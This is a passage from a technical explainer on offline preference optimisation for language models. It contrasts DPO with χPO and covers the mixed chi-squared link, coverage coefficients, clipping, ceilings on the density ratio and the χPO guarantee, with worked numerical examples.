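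E[log ρ(y⁺)] = ½ · E[Δ] − D_KL(π_ref ‖ π).

The average log-probability of preferred responses falls whenever the divergence exceeds half the average gap between the log-ratios of preferred and rejected responses. If the gap is 5 and the divergence is 4, the log-ratio averages −1.5 for preferred responses and −6.5 for rejected ones. When developers first fine-tune π_ref on the preferred responses alone, the fall is closer to inevitable, because those responses are then approximately samples from π_ref.

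Whether the fall does harm depends on which responses gain probability. *The Importance of Online Data* gives an example in which the best response gains. Three responses have the features (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1), and both the reward and the policy's log-probabilities are linear in those features. The rewards are 1, 5.5 and 10. (The paper prints them in the opposite order, which would make the unseen response the worst and contradict the paper's conclusion.) The reference policy gives each response probability ⅓, and the comparisons involve only the first two. From these comparisons, the model learns that moving from the first response to the second adds 4.5 to the reward. Moving from the second to the third is an equal step in the same direction, so the model correctly extrapolates that it adds another 4.5. At β = 5, the probabilities become 0.11, 0.26 and 0.64. The second response falls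 from ⅓ to 0.26, even though it wins almost every comparison, because probability moves to the better third response.

If the third response had been terrible, the same comparisons would have produced the same policy. Extrapolation works here only because the features predict the reward. The paper repeats the test with 100 responses, 16 features and 10,000 comparisons among the first 50 responses. Both DPO and online reinforcement learning lowered the average log-probability of preferred responses and raised the log-probability of the best response, which was not in the data. In a second test, 500 responses had no shared features and the comparisons covered only half of them. DPO again raised the average probability of the unseen half, but nothing in the data indicated which of those responses were good.

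Language models fall somewhere between these two cases. Shi, Land and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained Cohere's 7- and 35-billion-parameter Command R models using DPO, IPO and a hinge loss. They tried six settings of each method on two datasets, the public UltraFeedback with 62,600 training examples and a private one with over 100,000. They used a separate reward model to compare their models' outputs on 433 prompts with those of other companies' models.

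Neither raising the likelihood of preferred responses nor widening the gap between preferred and rejected ones reliably improved the results. The best models usually had intermediate values of both. With DPO and IPO on the 7B model, very large gaps coincided with worse performance after about 1,000 steps. In the summarisation experiments with Pythia models, win rates similarly improved and then declined as the log-probability of preferred responses fell. Shi and colleagues used a learned reward model as the judge, so their scores are an imperfect proxy for human preferences.

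Shi and colleagues attribute the early improvement to the more varied outputs that accompanied a moderate fall in likelihood. However, models that kept preferred responses more likely recalled facts better, scoring higher on two sets of trivia and general-knowledge questions. To detect when likelihood has fallen too far, they use the ten most likely next tokens. Under DPO and IPO, the entropy of these ten, a measure of how evenly they share their probability, rose at first and then dropped, often at about the same time as the win probability. Under the hinge loss, entropy kept rising but the ten tokens' combined probability shrank, so the model produced unlikely tokens more often. They warn that this can lead a model to switch languages in the middle of an answer. Both warning signs depend on the trained model's own output distribution, which a loss on fixed pairs does not measure.

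### What no offline method can avoid

Even with a better penalty, an offline method can fail because of what the data leave out. Suppose two worlds differ only in the reward of a response that never appears in the data. The datasets are identical, so any offline method returns the same policy in both. If the response is excellent in one world and terrible in the other, that policy must be wrong in at least one of them, unless outside information, such as informative features, favours one world. A pessimistic method avoids the response, which is safe but gives up the chance of finding a good one.

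*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) gives a rate for this limit. Its lower bound applies to any method, whatever its loss or divergence, that learns from n labelled pairs sampled from a fixed policy. The bound is for a setting with d possible responses, where the target policy π* spreads its probability almost evenly over them but the sampling policy makes most of them very rare. For some such target, the learned policy π̂ has an expected D_KL(π* ‖ π̂) of at least order C/n, up to a ceiling of 1/d². The coverage coefficient C compares how much the responses' features vary under the target and under the sampling policy. In this construction C grows like e^R, where R limits how far the target's log-probabilities can be from those of the sampling policy, so C is about 22,000 at R = 10.

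Collecting new comparisons from the policy as it improves can reduce the number needed. To bring the error in the policy's parameters down to ε, an offline learner needs on the order of C/ε² comparisons, while repeated rounds of DPO on fresh responses need roughly the larger of R²/ε² and C · log(R/ε). With R = 10 and ε = 0.1, ignoring constants and smaller logarithmic factors, that is about 2.2 million comparisons offline and 100,000 online. The online learner still needs a first batch of order C, because it also starts by sampling from the original policy.

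The bound is worst-case and assumes Bradley-Terry labels and a policy whose log-probabilities are linear in known features. It also measures distance from π*, which is stricter than measuring reward, since two different policies can earn the same reward. With a well-matched reference policy, C may be small and the bound harmless.

KL-regularised methods outside preference learning have the same requirement. *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (2026) studies learning from logged decisions and their rewards, and still has to assume that the logs cover the decisions the regularised optimum would make, a condition called single-policy concentrability. Kim and colleagues' lower bound likewise concerns coverage of the target. It does not imply that an offline method must also depend on the coverage of every other policy in the class, as DPO does. That extra dependence comes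 from the algorithm, and a different divergence could in principle remove it.

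## How χPO replaces the logarithm in DPO

Away from the data, reward errors can grow by a factor of √(C^π), which equals √(1 + 2 · D_χ²), so a penalty proportional to the chi-squared divergence eventually outgrows them. Huang and colleagues accordingly start from the RLHF objective with a different penalty:

maximise E_{y∼π}[r(x, y)] − β · D_χ²(π ‖ π_ref).

One way to optimise this objective is two-stage RLHF, in which PPO subtracts β · ρ instead of β log ρ from each response's reward. Huang and colleagues also analyse this method, as χ²-RLHF. To keep a few prompts with huge ratios from dominating the average, they replace ρ in the penalty with π/(π_ref + ηπ), which cannot exceed 1/η. If true rewards lie between 0 and R_max, their theorem allows η up to β/(8R_max). Even at that maximum, the penalty on a single response can reach 8R_max, which is larger than any possible reward.

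χPO avoids the reinforcement learning by repeating DPO's derivation with the new divergence. The derivation does not go through at once.

### Why chi-squared alone is not enough

DPO needs an identity that recovers the reward of every response from the optimal policy. *Beyond Reverse KL* gives the general form. For a suitable f-divergence, the optimal policy's density ratio ρ* satisfies

r(x, y) = β · f′(ρ*(y)) + Z(x),

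where Z(x) is the same for all responses to a prompt. (It takes the place of β log Z(x) in the KL case.) Z(x) again cancels in the margin, which is β · f′(ρ(y⁺)) − β · f′(ρ(y⁻)). *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* (2025) uses this same expression as a building block and combines it with outer losses other than the log-loss.

For chi-squared, f(ρ) = ½(ρ − 1)² and f′(ρ) = ρ − 1, which suggests using ρ itself as the link. But the chi-squared optimum can give a response a probability of exactly zero, and there the identity fails. Solving the maximisation gives

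ρ*(y) = max(0, 1 + (r(x, y) − λ)/β),

where λ is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. Any response whose reward is at least β below λ gets probability zero. Since mediocre and terrible responses can both end up at zero, the policy no longer contains enough information to recover their rewards.

The reference policy again gives A probability 0.9 and B probability 0.1, and their rewards are 0 and 1. At β = 0.5, the optimal policy's probability ratios to the reference are 0.8 for A and 2.8 for B, and β · (2.8 − 0.8) = 1 recovers the reward gap. At β = 0.05, the optimal policy always answers B. The ratios are then 0 and 10, so the recovered gap is 0.5, and any true gap above 0.5 would have produced the same policy. A model trained with this link could not give "B beats A" a probability above σ(0.5) = 0.62, although annotators choose B 73% of the time. The best available fit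 is still the right policy in this example, but it may not be with three or more responses.

KL avoids this problem because the derivative of ρ log ρ goes to minus infinity as ρ approaches 0. Moving a little probability to a response that has none would reduce the penalty at an infinite rate, so the optimal policy gives positive probability to every response that π_ref does.

### Adding KL back

Huang and colleagues therefore penalise the sum of the two divergences, which they call the mixed chi-squared divergence. Its function and derivative are

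f(ρ) = ½(ρ − 1)² + ρ log ρ and f′(ρ) = (ρ − 1) + (log ρ + 1) = ρ + log ρ.

This derivative is the χPO link, φ(ρ) = ρ + log ρ. The identity now holds for every response:

r*(x, y) = β · φ(ρ*(y)) + Z(x).

For the example with A and B, the table gives the probability of B, the better and rarer response, under the exact optimum for each penalty.

| β | KL | Chi-squared | KL plus chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|
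| 1 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 0.9996 | 1 | 0.72 |
| 0.05 | 0.99999998 | 1 | 0.9996 |

With both penalties, A keeps a probability of about 0.0004 at β = 0.05, which is enough for the link to recover the full reward gap of 1.

The chi-squared term supplies the pessimism, and the KL term makes the reparameterisation work. Huang and colleagues prove essentially the same guarantee for φ(ρ) = ρ + γ log ρ with any γ in (0, 1], which corresponds to a KL penalty of strength γβ. They caution that γ may matter more in practice than it does in the bound, because it also affects the range of the implicit rewards and whether the network can represent the optimum.

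### The objective and its clip

Substituting the new identity into the Bradley-Terry likelihood gives the χPO objective:

maximise Σ log σ(clip(β · φ(ρ(y⁺)) − β · φ(ρ(y⁻)))),

where the sum runs over the rows of the dataset and the clip replaces any value above 2R_max by 2R_max and any value below −2R_max by −2R_max. Zhou and colleagues leave the clip out when they introduce χPO, which makes the resemblance to DPO plainer.

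True rewards lie between 0 and R_max, so their differences never exceed R_max and clipping leaves them unchanged. The clip prevents a few extreme density ratios from dominating the fit. Setting the limit at 2R_max also helps the proof, because any estimated difference that reaches it must be wrong by at least R_max.

Huang and colleagues call it misguided to clip the implicit reward of each response separately, although this looks simpler. The correct value of β · φ(ρ) is r* − Z(x), and Z(x) is unknown, so a limit on single responses might exclude the optimal policy. One could in principle discard every policy whose implicit reward differences are too large, but Huang and colleagues clip the differences instead because this filtering may be computationally difficult. It would require checking all pairs of responses for every candidate policy.

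### From rewards to probabilities

To see which policy the objective aims for, we need to invert the link. If ρ + log ρ = z, then exponentiating both sides gives ρ · e^ρ = e^z. The Lambert function W₀ solves equations of this kind: for y ≥ 0, W₀(y) is the number w for which w · e^w = y. So ρ = W₀(e^z), and the optimal policy is

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · W₀(exp((r*(x, y) − Z(x))/β)).

Under KL, the corresponding factor is the exponential. Unlike the KL constant, Z(x) has no simple formula here, but training doesn't need to compute it.

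| z | KL: e^z | χPO: W₀(e^z) |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.0067 | 0.0067 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 1 |
| 5 | 148 | 3.7 |
| 10 | 22,026 | 7.9 |
| 20 | 485 million | 17.2 |

The inverse link is roughly exponential below z = 1, where it lies between e^(z−e) and e^z, and roughly linear above 1, where it lies between z/2 and z. χPO therefore suppresses bad responses about as sharply as DPO does, but promotes good ones far more slowly. Huang and colleagues describe the resulting policy as heavy-tailed, meaning it leaves more probability on responses other than the most likely one.

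DPO and χPO can learn the same reward function and differ only in how they turn it into a policy. Suppose we fix a set of candidate reward functions and let each method search over the policies that those rewards induce through its own link. Maximum likelihood then selects the same reward estimate r̂ for both. As β grows, both policies approach π_ref, and as β shrinks, both concentrate on the response with the highest estimated reward.

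At moderate values of β, the two formulas can give very different probabilities. Suppose r̂ gives one response a reward of 1 and all the others 0, and π_ref produces the favoured response once in a million samples. At β = 0.05, the KL formula gives that response a probability of 0.998, while the χPO formula gives it a probability of 18 in a million. If the high score is an estimation error, it makes the KL policy produce that response almost every time but barely affects the χPO policy.

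If the score is correct, however, χPO gains almost nothing from it. Giving the response a probability of one half would require β ≈ 0.072 under KL and β ≈ 0.000002 under χPO. The link does not distinguish rare good responses from rare mistakes, so the protection against mistakes also limits how much χPO raises the probability of rare good responses.

### Ceilings on the density ratio

The same reasoning gives a limit for any reward function with values between 0 and R_max. Average the identity for r* over responses from π_ref. The average of ρ* is 1 and the average of log ρ* cannot be positive, so the average reward is at most β + Z(x). Rewards are never negative, hence Z(x) ≥ −β. The identity then gives φ(ρ*) ≤ 1 + R_max/β, and since the inverse link is at most z above 1,

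ρ*(y) ≤ 1 + R_max/β.

Under KL, the ceiling is exp(R_max/β). Huang and colleagues show that both ceilings are of the right order in general, so the gap between them is not a result of a loose proof. With R_max = 1 and β = 0.05, the KL ceiling is about 5 × 10⁸ and the χPO ceiling is 21. Reducing β to 0.005 raises them to about 7 × 10⁸⁶ and 201.

A system that draws 21 responses from π_ref and returns the best one also has density ratios of at most 21. A limit of this size allows useful improvement but stops the policy from settling on one exact wording of a long answer.

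The lower limit on the ratio remains exponential, of order exp(−R_max/β), under both penalties. It comes from the KL term.

These ceilings apply only to the exact optimum, so other policies that fit the labels can exceed them. In the earlier three-response example, suppose the unseen third response has a reference probability of one in a million. A policy could move 10% of its probability to that response without changing the margin between the other two, so χPO's loss would also stay the same. The third response's density ratio would then be about 100,000.

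At β = 0.05, DPO's link gives the third response an implicit reward only 0.58 above the others, which is plausible if true rewards run from 0 to 1. With χPO's link, the difference is about 5,000. This matters because the guarantee for χPO assumes a limit on such differences for every policy in the class, and with χPO's link even a generous limit excludes the bad policy.

### The gradient

The derivative of the link is φ′(ρ) = 1 + 1/ρ, and the gradient of ρ is ρ · ∇log π. Their product is

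∇φ(ρ) = (1 + ρ) · ∇log π(y | x).

With p again standing for the probability that the model gives to the observed label, the gradient of the χPO loss on pairs inside the clip is

∇L = −β · E[(1 − p) · ((1 + ρ(y⁺)) · ∇log π(y⁺ | x) − (1 + ρ(y⁻)) · ∇log π(y⁻ | x))].

DPO has the same gradient without the factors 1 + ρ. When training starts, every ratio is 1 and both factors are 2, so χPO initially behaves like DPO with twice the β. The two methods therefore differ in strength at equal β, even before any ratio has become large.

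As training separates the responses, their factors diverge. A rejected response with a ratio near 0 has a factor of about 1, as in DPO, while a preferred response that has become five times as likely has a factor of 6. For the earlier pair with log-ratios of +2 and −3 at β = 0.1, DPO gives the observed label a probability of 0.62 and χPO gives it 0.77. Although χPO's remaining error is smaller, it pushes the preferred response up five times as strongly as DPO does, and pushes the rejected one down about 0.6 times as strongly.

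The margin also grows faster in χPO, so the policy reaches the preference probability in the data after a smaller change. The stronger push therefore does not necessarily take the policy further from π_ref. The factor also applies to downward pushes. If the annotator had instead chosen the response with the log-ratio of −3, χPO would push the more likely response down about ten times as strongly as DPO. A response that training has promoted heavily therefore loses probability quickly when the annotator prefers the other response.

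This may also affect the fall in preferred responses' probabilities that often accompanies DPO. χPO pushes the preferred response up more strongly than it pushes the rejected one down whenever ρ(y⁺) exceeds ρ(y⁻), whereas DPO pushes equally in both directions. The difference shrinks if both ratios are already small, because both factors are then close to 1.

### Density ratios of long responses

The ratio ρ in the link is computed over the whole response, so it is the product of the token ratios. Huang and colleagues also write χPO for a model that chooses one token at a time, and the link still applies to this product. Applying ρ + log ρ to each token's ratio and adding the results would be a different algorithm.

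Because ρ is a product of per-token probability ratios, it can become large quickly. If training raises the log-probability of each of 100 tokens by 0.1, an increase of about 11% in each token's probability, the log-ratio is 10 and ρ is about 22,000. At β = 0.05, the response's implicit reward is 0.5 under DPO's link and about 1,100 under χPO's. If an annotator rejected this response in favour of one whose probability had not changed, the unclipped gradient would have a factor of about 22,000, and this one pair could outweigh the rest of the batch.

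The clip prevents such an explosion by setting the pair's gradient to zero, but this can stop training on the pair after only small changes in token probabilities. With R_max = 1 and β = 0.05, if the rejected response's probability is unchanged, the margin reaches its limit of 2 when the preferred response is about 37 times as likely as under the reference policy. For a 100-token response, this requires an average increase of only 4% in each token's probability. Under DPO's link, the same margin would require 49%.

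Zero gradient does little harm when the model ranks a pair correctly, since the correct ranking already has a predicted probability of 0.88. But a pair ranked wrongly by the same amount also has zero gradient, whereas DPO would give it one of its largest weights. Under χPO, the model can correct that ranking only if updates from other pairs change the probabilities of the two responses. Huang and colleagues' guarantee concerns the exact maximiser of the objective, so it does not rule out gradient descent getting stuck in these flat regions.

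### What the experiments implemented

The version of the χPO paper published at the ICLR conference introduces the method as a "theoretical algorithm", and Huang and colleagues had to modify it for their experiments. They built on the DPO trainer in TRL (Transformer Reinforcement Learning), an open-source library. A DPO trainer already computes the log-ratios, so the basic change is to add the exponential of each one. But they report that the density ratios sometimes made training unstable, and that a more general link worked better:

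φ(ρ) = exp(clip(α · log ρ)) + γ · log ρ.

Here the clip restricts α · log ρ to the range from −88 to 20. The lower limit guards against underflow, where a number becomes too small for the computer to represent accurately. The value e^(−88) is about 6 × 10^(−39), near the bottom of the range of ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. The upper limit is meant to reduce numerical instability. Huang and colleagues justify it by the ceiling on ρ, but that ceiling is 21 at β = 0.05 and R_max = 1, while the clip with α = 1 allows ratios up to 485 million. The upper limit therefore mainly prevents numerical problems and does little to enforce the ceiling.

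This clip also removes less of the gradient than the clip on the margin. When it binds, only the exponential term stops contributing to the gradient, while the γ · log ρ term still contributes as in DPO. The published settings do not give a value for R_max, which is unknown for human preferences, so it is unclear whether the experiments also clipped the margin.

Within its limits, the modified link is ρ^α + γ log ρ. An α below 1 shrinks large ratios. With α = ¼, the ratio of 22,000 becomes about 12 in the first term. The corresponding penalty is stronger than KL and weaker than chi-squared. Huang and colleagues say their proof technique also gives single-policy guarantees for this penalty, at a slower rate in the number of comparisons, but they do not write out the analysis.

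They report trying α = ¼ and α = 1, with γ = 0.1 and γ = 1, but their table of settings lists α as 1.25 and 2. The table probably gives 1 + α, the order of the corresponding divergence. If so, the settings were as follows. The last column comes from the gradient at the start of training, where the factor on each response is α + γ.

| β | Passes through the data | α | γ | Initially acts like DPO with |
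|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | ¼ | 1 | 1.25β |
| 0.05 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2β |
| 0.05 | 4 | ¼ | 0.1 | 0.35β |
| 0.005 | 1, 2 and 4 | ¼ | 0.1 | 0.35β |

Only the run with two passes at β = 0.05 used the link ρ + log ρ. The others used a softer penalty. Huang and colleagues also chose α and γ by a small search at each β, whereas DPO does not have these extra parameters to tune. The win rates are therefore evidence about a family of related links more than about the exact objective in the theorem.

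## What χPO guarantees, and on what assumptions

χPO is guaranteed to train a policy nearly as good as any policy that the data cover well, but it is not guaranteed to find the best response. An example from Huang and colleagues, with one prompt and four responses, shows the difference.

### A wrong reward for an unseen response

Suppose the dataset has n = 100 pairs sampled from π_ref, which produces one of four responses. A safe response has probability ½ and a true reward of ½. Two rare responses have probability 1/(2n) = 0.005 each, and one of them is excellent while the other is worthless. The fourth response is common and also worthless. The learner is given all of this except which rare response is excellent, so it has two candidate reward functions to choose from.

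About 13% of datasets contain neither rare response. Both reward functions then fit the labels equally well, and the learner may pick the wrong one. The table shows what DPO and χPO do with the wrong reward at β = 0.1.

| Response | π_ref | True reward | Fitted reward | DPO | χPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.5 | ½ | ½ | 0.40 | 0.93 |
| Excellent | 0.005 | 1 | 0 | 0.00003 | 0.0004 |
| Bad | 0.005 | 0 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.03 |
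| Common | 0.49 | 0 | 0 | 0.003 | 0.04 |

DPO makes the bad response about 119 times as likely as it was under π_ref, while χPO makes it 5.7 times as likely. A policy that always gives the safe response earns ½. χPO's policy earns 0.47, which is 0.03 less. DPO's policy earns 0.20, which is 0.30 less than the safe policy and also below the 0.255 that π_ref earns.

Huang and colleagues point out that DPO lowers the probability of every response in the dataset here, including the safe one, which wins most of its comparisons. χPO raises the probability of the safe response from 0.5 to 0.93.

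DPO does better with a larger β, as the next table shows.

| β | DPO: probability of bad response | DPO: loss | χPO: probability of bad response | χPO: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| 0.05 | 0.995 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.19 |

Each method loses reward at both ends of the table. If β is too small, the policy relies too much on the fitted reward, and if β is too large, the policy stays close to π_ref and keeps giving the common worthless response. χPO has the heavier penalty at any given β, so at 0.2 and 0.5 it stays closer to π_ref and does worse. A fair comparison uses each method's best β. DPO's smallest loss of reward is about 0.082, near β = 0.22, and χPO's is about 0.022, near β = 0.07.

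Huang and colleagues say that no choice of β gives DPO comparable performance, but this problem alone does not show a dramatic separation. If β = 1/log n, DPO's loss shrinks roughly as 1/√n, which is the rate that the theorem below promises for χPO. (χPO's own best loss is much smaller: at n = 10,000 it is about 0.0003, against DPO's 0.01.)

The stronger claim comes from an extended construction with a second, equally common prompt. On that prompt the safe response is better than the rest by only log 2/(2 log n), which is 0.075 at n = 100. Because of the original prompt, DPO's loss is at least 1/16 for any β below 1/(2 log n). But a β above that threshold raises the safe response's probability on the second prompt from ½ to at most ⅔, and DPO's loss is then at least log 2/(16 log n). This lower bound falls to 0.001 only when n is about 10^19, whereas a loss that shrinks as 1/√n reaches 0.001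 with about a million pairs, ignoring constants. The result also covers DPO with an added supervised term that rewards responses that are likely under π_ref.

As n grows, the construction makes the rare responses rarer and narrows the reward gap on the second prompt. It therefore shows that, for every dataset size, there is a problem on which DPO fails at every β, but not that DPO learns this slowly on any one fixed problem. The bad outcome also requires an unlucky dataset, which the proof shows has probability at least 6%, and an unlucky choice between the two rewards.

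### The theorem

Write C for the coverage coefficient of a comparator policy π*, and let

ε = V_max · e^(2R_max) · √(log(|Π|/δ)/n).

As before, true rewards lie between 0 and R_max. V_max is the largest difference in implicit reward between two responses to the same prompt under any policy in the class. |Π| is the number of policies in the class, and δ is the probability with which the guarantee may fail. Huang and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the policy π̂ that χPO returns satisfies

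J(π*) − J(π̂) ≲ ε · √C + β · C + ε²/β

for every comparator π* at once. The symbol ≲ hides a constant factor that does not depend on the problem.

Only the comparator's coverage appears on the right-hand side of the bound, so this is a single-policy guarantee. Other policies in the class that are badly covered can still enlarge the bound by increasing V_max, but their coverage coefficients do not enter it. *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment* (2025), which adapts χPO to privatised labels, calls the single-policy guarantee the key benefit of adding the chi-squared term.

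With β chosen well, the bound becomes a multiple of ε · √C. The number of pairs needed to come within a given distance of π* is then proportional to C, and halving the distance takes four times as many pairs. In the four-response problem, the safe response has C = 2, so χPO can match it to within about 1/√n. The excellent response has C = 2n, so the factor √(C/n) stays at √2 however large n becomes, and the theorem gives no useful guarantee for that response. No offline method could have a better guarantee, because the dataset often does not contain the excellent response.

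### How the proof works

The proof treats χPO as fitting a reward model r̂ = β · φ(ρ̂), where ρ̂ is the density ratio of the trained policy to π_ref. Maximising the χPO objective then fits r̂ to the preference labels by maximum likelihood. If the policy class contains the policy that is optimal for the regularised objective under the true reward, standard results bound the error of the predicted preference probabilities on response pairs drawn from π_ref.

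Converting the error in probabilities into an error in rewards introduces the factor e^(2R_max), because the sigmoid is nearly flat when the reward gap is large. The better response is preferred with probability 0.993 at a gap of 5 and 0.998 at a gap of 6, so telling the two gaps apart takes many labels. The conversion also introduces V_max, because of the pairs on which the clip binds. These pairs must be uncommon, since their reward differences are wrong by at least R_max, but the unclipped error on each can be as large as about V_max. The resulting root-mean-square error of r̂'s reward differences is of order ε, as long as both responses come from π_ref.

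Next, we replace one of those two responses with a response from another policy π. The average absolute error is then at most √(C^π) · ε, as in the earlier coverage bound. For the comparator, this gives the first term of the theorem. For the trained policy π̂, it gives √Ĉ · ε, where Ĉ is the coverage coefficient of π̂. So far this is only an all-policy guarantee, because nothing yet limits Ĉ.

To control Ĉ, the proof uses a fact about the link. Any policy with positive probabilities maximises the regularised objective for its own implicit reward:

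π̂ maximises E_π[r̂] − β · D_mix(π ‖ π_ref), where D_mix is the mixed chi-squared divergence.

Moving a little probability to a response y raises the average reward at the rate r̂(y) and the penalty at the rate β · f′(ρ̂(y)). Because the link is f′, these rates are equal for every response, so no small reallocation improves the objective. The objective is concave, so no large reallocation does either. This holds whether or not the policy has learned anything from the labels. DPO's policy has the same property with the KL penalty.

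Since π̂ scores at least as well as π* on this objective, the true shortfall satisfies

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ [ε · √C + β · D_mix(π* ‖ π_ref)] + [ε · √Ĉ − β · D_mix(π̂ ‖ π_ref)].

The first bracket involves only the comparator, and its penalty is at most 1.5 · β · C. In the second bracket, the reward error grows with the square root of Ĉ, while the penalty is at least ½ · β · (Ĉ − 1), so the penalty exceeds the error once Ĉ is large enough. The bracket is largest when √Ĉ = ε/β, where it is at most ε²/(2β) + β/2. The bound therefore doesn't depend on the coverage of the policy that training returns.

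A KL penalty cannot do the same. Suppose ε = 0.01 and β = 0.1, and consider a policy that always gives a response whose probability under π_ref is one in a million. The bound on the reward error is 0.01 · √1,000,000 = 10. The KL penalty is 0.1 · log 1,000,000, or about 1.4, which is too small to offset that bound, while the chi-squared penalty is about 50,000.

### Bias, overoptimisation and the choice of β

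The two terms of the theorem that contain β pull in opposite directions. β · C is a bias: even if r̂ were exactly right, the penalty would hold the policy back from matching π*. The term ε²/β, which shrinks as 1/(βn) when data are added, limits the damage from overoptimisation. They are equal when

β = ε/√C,

and then both equal ε · √C. If ε = 0.05 and C = 4, the balancing value is 0.025, and every term is 0.1. Making β ten times larger raises the bias to 1, and making it ten times smaller raises the overoptimisation term to 1. A larger dataset calls for a smaller β, in proportion to 1/√n.

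Calculating this β requires knowing C for the policy one hopes to match. Setting β = ε avoids this, but the bound then grows with C instead of √C. For a comparator with C = 100, the bound is about ten times larger, and removing that factor by adding data would take about a hundred times as many pairs. Huang and colleagues also prove that a single β gives the better rate against all comparators at once, at least when the policy class comes from a class of bounded rewards. But this value depends on the true reward and the coverage of every policy, and they say it is unclear how to choose it from data. In practice, developers train with several values and compare the resulting models, which requires new judgements on new responses that the theorem does not account for.

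The theorem is more useful for showing which quantities matter than for predicting how much data a language model needs. In the four-response problem, with R_max = 1, V_max = 2, two policies in the class and δ = 0.05, ε is about 2.8 at n = 100. The bound against the safe response is then about 4, although no policy can lose more than ½ against it. Bringing the leading term down to 0.1 would require about 160,000 pairs, even ignoring the hidden constant, whereas the actual loss with 100 pairs and the wrong reward was 0.03. The number of policies is another obstacle for neural networks. With a billion 16-bit weights, log |Π| is about 11 billion, although more refined measures of the class's size can reduce this.

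### The policy class must contain a moving target

Realisability assumes that the policy class contains the exact optimum for the mixed chi-squared penalty at the chosen β. The optimum depends on β, so a class that satisfies the assumption at β = 0.1 may fail it at β = 0.05. The β recommended in the theorem shrinks as the dataset grows, so the class must contain the optimum for every β in that sequence.

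One way to guarantee this is to start with a class of reward functions that includes r*, and to define the policy class as the set of χPO optima for those rewards. The policy class then changes with β so that it always contains the optimum for r*. The claim that DPO and χPO learn the same reward and differ only in how they use it relies on the same construction. In the four-response problem, each method has its own pair of policies, built from the same two rewards.

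When a developer trains the same network with each loss, the set of possible policies is fixed, but the two links turn it into different sets of implicit rewards. Suppose π_ref gives three responses equal probability, and the network can only produce policies with probabilities proportional to 1, e^θ and e^(2θ). Under DPO's link, the implicit rewards are always evenly spaced. Under χPO's link with β = 1 and θ = 1, the two gaps are 1.46 and 2.26. Only DPO can exactly fit true rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and only χPO can exactly fit true rewards with gaps of 1.46 and 2.26.

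So replacing DPO's link with χPO's in an existing trainer may also change the reward that the model learns. A large network may be flexible enough that this matters little, but the theorem does not show this. When the policy class does not contain the target policy, the learned policy can depend on which pairs the developers happened to collect, as Gopalan and colleagues showed for DPO.

### Bounded implicit rewards

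The theorem's bound grows in proportion to V_max, so the number of pairs needed for a given accuracy grows with V_max squared. If the class is built from rewards between 0 and R_max, then V_max is at most 2R_max. A general network has no such limit. In the previous section's example, the policy made each of a response's 100 tokens about 11% more likely, which gave the response an implicit reward of about 1,100 at β = 0.05. A class that contains this policy has a V_max of at least about 1,100, so it requires roughly 300,000 times as many pairs as a class with V_max = 2.

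Clipping the margin does not remove V_max from the theorem, and filtering such policies out of the class may be impractical.

A limit on V_max forces every density ratio in the class to be at most about V_max/β. No policy in the class is then very badly covered, which might seem to assume the problem away. Huang and colleagues reply that χPO loses nothing from the limit, because its optimum already satisfies it. The same approach does not work for DPO, because its KL-regularised optimum can have ratios as large as exp(R_max/β), and a class with small ratios would exclude that optimum.

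They also note that combining an all-policy guarantee with this limit gives a weaker result. The trained policy's error would be ε · √(V_max/β), and balancing this against the bias β · C would make the loss shrink as n^(−1/3) instead of n^(−1/2). Ignoring constants, reducing the loss to 0.01 would take a million pairs instead of 10,000.

The two-stage version, χ²-RLHF, avoids V_max because it fits an explicit reward model, whose outputs a developer can restrict to the range from 0 to R_max. Its guarantee has the same form as χPO's, with R_max in place of V_max, plus two terms. The first accounts for optimising on a finite sample of prompts and shrinks as that sample grows. These prompts need no labels, so they are cheap to collect. The second accounts for any failure of the reinforcement learning algorithm to reach the optimum. χPO's theorem has no corresponding term because it assumes that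 training finds the exact maximiser.

### Strong preferences

The number of pairs needed grows with the square of e^(2R_max), which is e^(4R_max). This squared factor is 55 at R_max = 1 and about 163,000 at R_max = 3, where the best response beats the worst 95% of the time. At R_max = 5 it is about 485 million. Huang and colleagues call this exponential dependence an intrinsic feature of the Bradley-Terry model and say that all earlier work on the problem has it.

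The factor is a worst case over reward gaps. If most pairs in a dataset have small gaps, the labels are more informative than the bound suggests. The theorem gives no tighter bound for such a dataset, because the few pairs with large gaps might be the ones that matter for the comparator.

### Coverage of long responses

χPO competes with any well-covered policy, but it is not obvious that any good policy for long text is well covered. Even a coefficient of only 1.1 for each token compounds to about 13,800 over 100 tokens.

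A trained model's coefficient C is at least exp(D_KL), where D_KL is its KL divergence, because the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithm. The 1.4-billion-parameter summarisation model mentioned earlier had a KL divergence of 27.1 even after an added penalty on fresh samples, so its coefficient is at least about 6 × 10^11. The theorem therefore gives no useful guarantee of matching such a policy with a realistic dataset, however good the policy may be.

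The theorem is most informative about comparators that choose among responses π_ref already tends to produce. For example, a system that returns the best of 16 responses from π_ref has a C of at most 16, whatever the length of the text. Matching this system requires at most 16 times as many pairs as matching π_ref itself, and the system may be considerably better than π_ref.

The coefficient also ignores similarity between responses. It treats two paraphrases as unrelated, even though a label on one is informative about the other. Coefficients based on features can be far smaller. *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three responses whose features are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The third response may be arbitrarily rare in the data, which makes its density ratio arbitrarily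 large. But its reward is the sum of the other two rewards, so the learner can still estimate it accurately, and the feature-based coefficient stays below a small constant. Kim and colleagues likewise note that the feature-based coefficient in their analysis may be much smaller than the largest density ratio. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that some earlier guarantees use these tighter measures and that their own techniques do not appear to achieve this.

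### Data from a different model

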